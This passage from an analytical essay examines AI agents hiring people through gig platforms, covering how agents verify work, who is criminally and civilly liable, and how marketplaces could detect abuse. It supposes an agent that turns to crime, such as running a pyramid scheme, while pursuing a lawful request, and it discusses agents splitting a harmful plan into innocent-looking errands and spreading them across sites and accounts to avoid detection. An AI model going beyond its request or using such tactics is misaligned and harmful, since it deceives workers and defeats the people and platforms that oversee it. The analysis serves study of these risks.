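The February study reported that more than nine in ten listings allowed remote work, while the later figure was 48.5% asking for physical action. These figures may not conflict, because the first comes from a box that the requester ticks and the second from people reading the text. The market may also have changed.

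The table measures requests, so it doesn't show whether workers complied or whether anyone examined the proof. It also overstates how much effort goes into checking, because the coders didn't separate evidence from the product itself. When a customer wants pictures of a shop front, for example, the photograph is both the product and the evidence.

Listings labelled as coming from agents asked for physical action more often than those labelled human (75.0% against 44.7%) and for photographs more often (56.9% against 35.1%). The study's hypothesis is that this may be because agents have no bodies. Another possible explanation is that agents' listings were much more likely to be for field research, which involves going somewhere and taking pictures whoever orders it.

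A photograph is weak proof now that image generators are good and free. How reliable must the agent's checks be? Suppose a job pays $w$ and costs the worker $c$ in time and travel, and the agent catches a faked result with probability $q$ and then pays nothing. An honest worker gains $w-c$, and a cheat gains $(1-q)w$ on average. Honesty pays better when

$$q > \frac{c}{w}$$

For a $25 job that costs the worker $15, the agent has to catch more than 60% of fakes to deter cheating. Raising the pay to $50 lowers that threshold to 30%. Sending a second person to check 60% of the jobs is cheaper, since at $25 a visit it adds an average of $15 per job. These thresholds are probably too high, because many workers are honest anyway and would-be cheats who want more jobs have a reputation to protect.

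Live video is harder to fake than a photograph, particularly if the agent asks for something unpredictable, as the detection system that Firc and colleagues tested does. Sometimes the agent doesn't need the worker's evidence. In the Barcelona job, the check was whether David had a Pepsi. Many legal acts can also be checked independently. A recorded deed appears in a county register and a new company in a public database, and an agent can look up both. So verification is hardest for inspections and errands, and easiest for the formal acts that presence requirements protect, except voting, because a secret ballot is designed to prevent anyone from checking how a person voted.

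Proof that a worker did the task also gives investigators evidence. An agent that requires each worker to show their face, share their location and submit a time-stamped video collects records of its own operation, and the worker keeps a copy. An AI that wants to hide its activity must either trust strangers without this proof or create a record of what they did.

### Who is liable

If a hired person does something unlawful without knowing what it was for, English criminal law usually treats them as not guilty and the person who used them as having committed the crime personally. Lawyers call the unwitting person an innocent agent. In the classic case, *Saunders and Archer*, from the sixteenth century, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate a little and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not guilty of any crime. American federal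 law reaches a similar result by punishing anyone who wilfully causes another person to do a criminal act.

Joshua Krook, a legal researcher, argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that this doctrine breaks down when software gives the orders. The doctrine passes blame from the worker to whoever set the act in motion, but an AI has no legal personality and, in law, no guilty mind. If the AI's user asked for something lawful and its developer didn't foresee the crime, perhaps no one is guilty. For example, a user might tell an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discover that it has hired people to run a pyramid scheme.

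The worker's protection depends on real ignorance. An English court held in *Johnson v Youden* (1950) that an accomplice must know the essential facts of the offence, but somebody who suspects the truth and takes care not to ask may count as knowing. Krook works through five situations. If the worker knew nothing, the results for everyone else are:

| Situation | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent turns to crime while pursuing a lawful request | Not liable | Not liable |
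| The user orders a crime | Liable | Possibly, for criminal negligence |
| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable in practice | Unlikely |
| Several users give instructions | Depends on each one's intent | Unlikely |
| Agents instruct other agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely |

Counting the software and the worker as well gives 20 combinations. Krook finds no liability in nine of them and concludes that criminal law needs reform. That count exaggerates the problem, because five of the nine involve the software, which can't be guilty in any situation. A victim needs at least one human to be answerable, and one is when a user orders the crime, which is surely the most common situation so far. An anonymous user is guilty too, but is hard to find, like any anonymous criminal. The first situation is a real gap in the law, and the last could be one if the original request was innocent.

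Some of the English law in the article is also out of date. It relies on a 1985 decision that someone is guilty of an accomplice's further crime if they foresaw it as possible, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016) and held that foresight is only evidence of intent. A user whose agent goes further than asked is therefore harder to convict than Krook suggests. The article understates the liability of helpers, who it says are not liable if the crime never happens. Since the Serious Crime Act 2007 it has been an offence to encourage or assist a crime whether or not anyone commits it. The article also gives the wrong founder and launch year for RentAHuman, which doesn't affect the argument.

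Ignorance is a weaker defence in a civil claim. Under English law, a worker who collects someone else's goods for a client, honestly believing that the client owns them, may have to pay the owner what the goods are worth. Whether the victim can also sue the business behind the agent may depend on the worker's status. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, while customers of independent contractors generally aren't. Courts already disagree about the status of gig workers. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that Uber drivers are "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, while an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers this January. JURIST points out that the more exactly software dictates a task, the stronger the case for employment. By that reasoning, the Porto job looks a lot like employment, even though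 it lasted only ten minutes, because its place, pace and length were all fixed.

Krook proposes several reforms:

- strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for users and workers who ignore commonly known risks of AI agents
- a crime of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards
- strict liability for developers whose systems cause large-scale harm
- a rule, borrowed from Australia, that infers a company's intentions from its systems and policies

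Strict liability for workers seems the weakest of these. It would require them to be careful with AI customers, though the February labels identified nearly every customer as human. It would make workers warier and more likely to report a strange job, but it would also punish people who could not have seen the risk. Whoever connects the agent to a payment card knows that it is an AI and roughly what they asked it to do. Making that person register and answer for the agent's hiring would close more of the gap with less harm to innocent people, though it would miss an agent using a stolen card.

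### Splitting up a plan

JURIST and Krook both warn that an agent could divide a harmful project into errands that each look innocent. In the friction model, this makes each appearance less risky but requires more of them. Dividing the work probably favours the agent at first, since a person who only confirms a shop's opening hours has nothing to report. Human organisers can do the same, but they usually need a few lieutenants who know more of the plan, whereas an agent can keep all of it to itself.

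However, the errands leave traces in one place, the site itself. Using only public data, Mehta and Deshkumar tied 20 listings to one account that kept changing its name. The site could look for such patterns far more easily. In February it doesn't seem to have screened listings at all, and some openly asked for help with fraud. Seven simple rules, such as flagging requests to move payment off the site, would have caught 52 listings, 51 of which the researchers judged abusive. They wrote the rules after reading the same listings, so the rules would do less well on new ones, and a careful poster could avoid the words that trigger them.

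An agent could also spread its errands across several sites, including the ordinary job boards that North Korea's recruiters use. It would then need more accounts and payment methods, each with its own identity check.

### Whose presence an agent can buy

An agent has little trouble meeting a rule that accepts anyone's presence, because it can pay a stranger to collect a parcel, look at a building or watch somebody sign a will. The median listing in February had 29 applicants, but it is uncertain whether a willing person lives near enough and will turn up. Neither study measured how often accepted jobs were completed to the customer's satisfaction.

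Some rules that require a named person leave no choice about who it is. Only the owner can sell a field, and only the accused can stand trial. A marketplace can't supply these people, so an agent needs their cooperation or an impostor. Other rules let the applicant choose the person, as with a company's director or the holder of a new bank account. An agent can recruit a stranger for these roles, but it then depends on that person's goodwill, which a $25 errand fee doesn't secure.

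Delegation lets an AI agent hire someone to appear at a government office, but the agent can't hire the official, short of bribery, and the official can still say no. Someone hired that morning will struggle with a question the agent didn't expect. An agent does better when the official decides on paper. For example, the AI that ran Andon Labs' café in Stockholm got its permit after correcting its sketch. If the official insists on a meeting, the agent has to send someone who understands the project well enough to defend it, and that person will also understand it well enough to refuse to take part or to report it.
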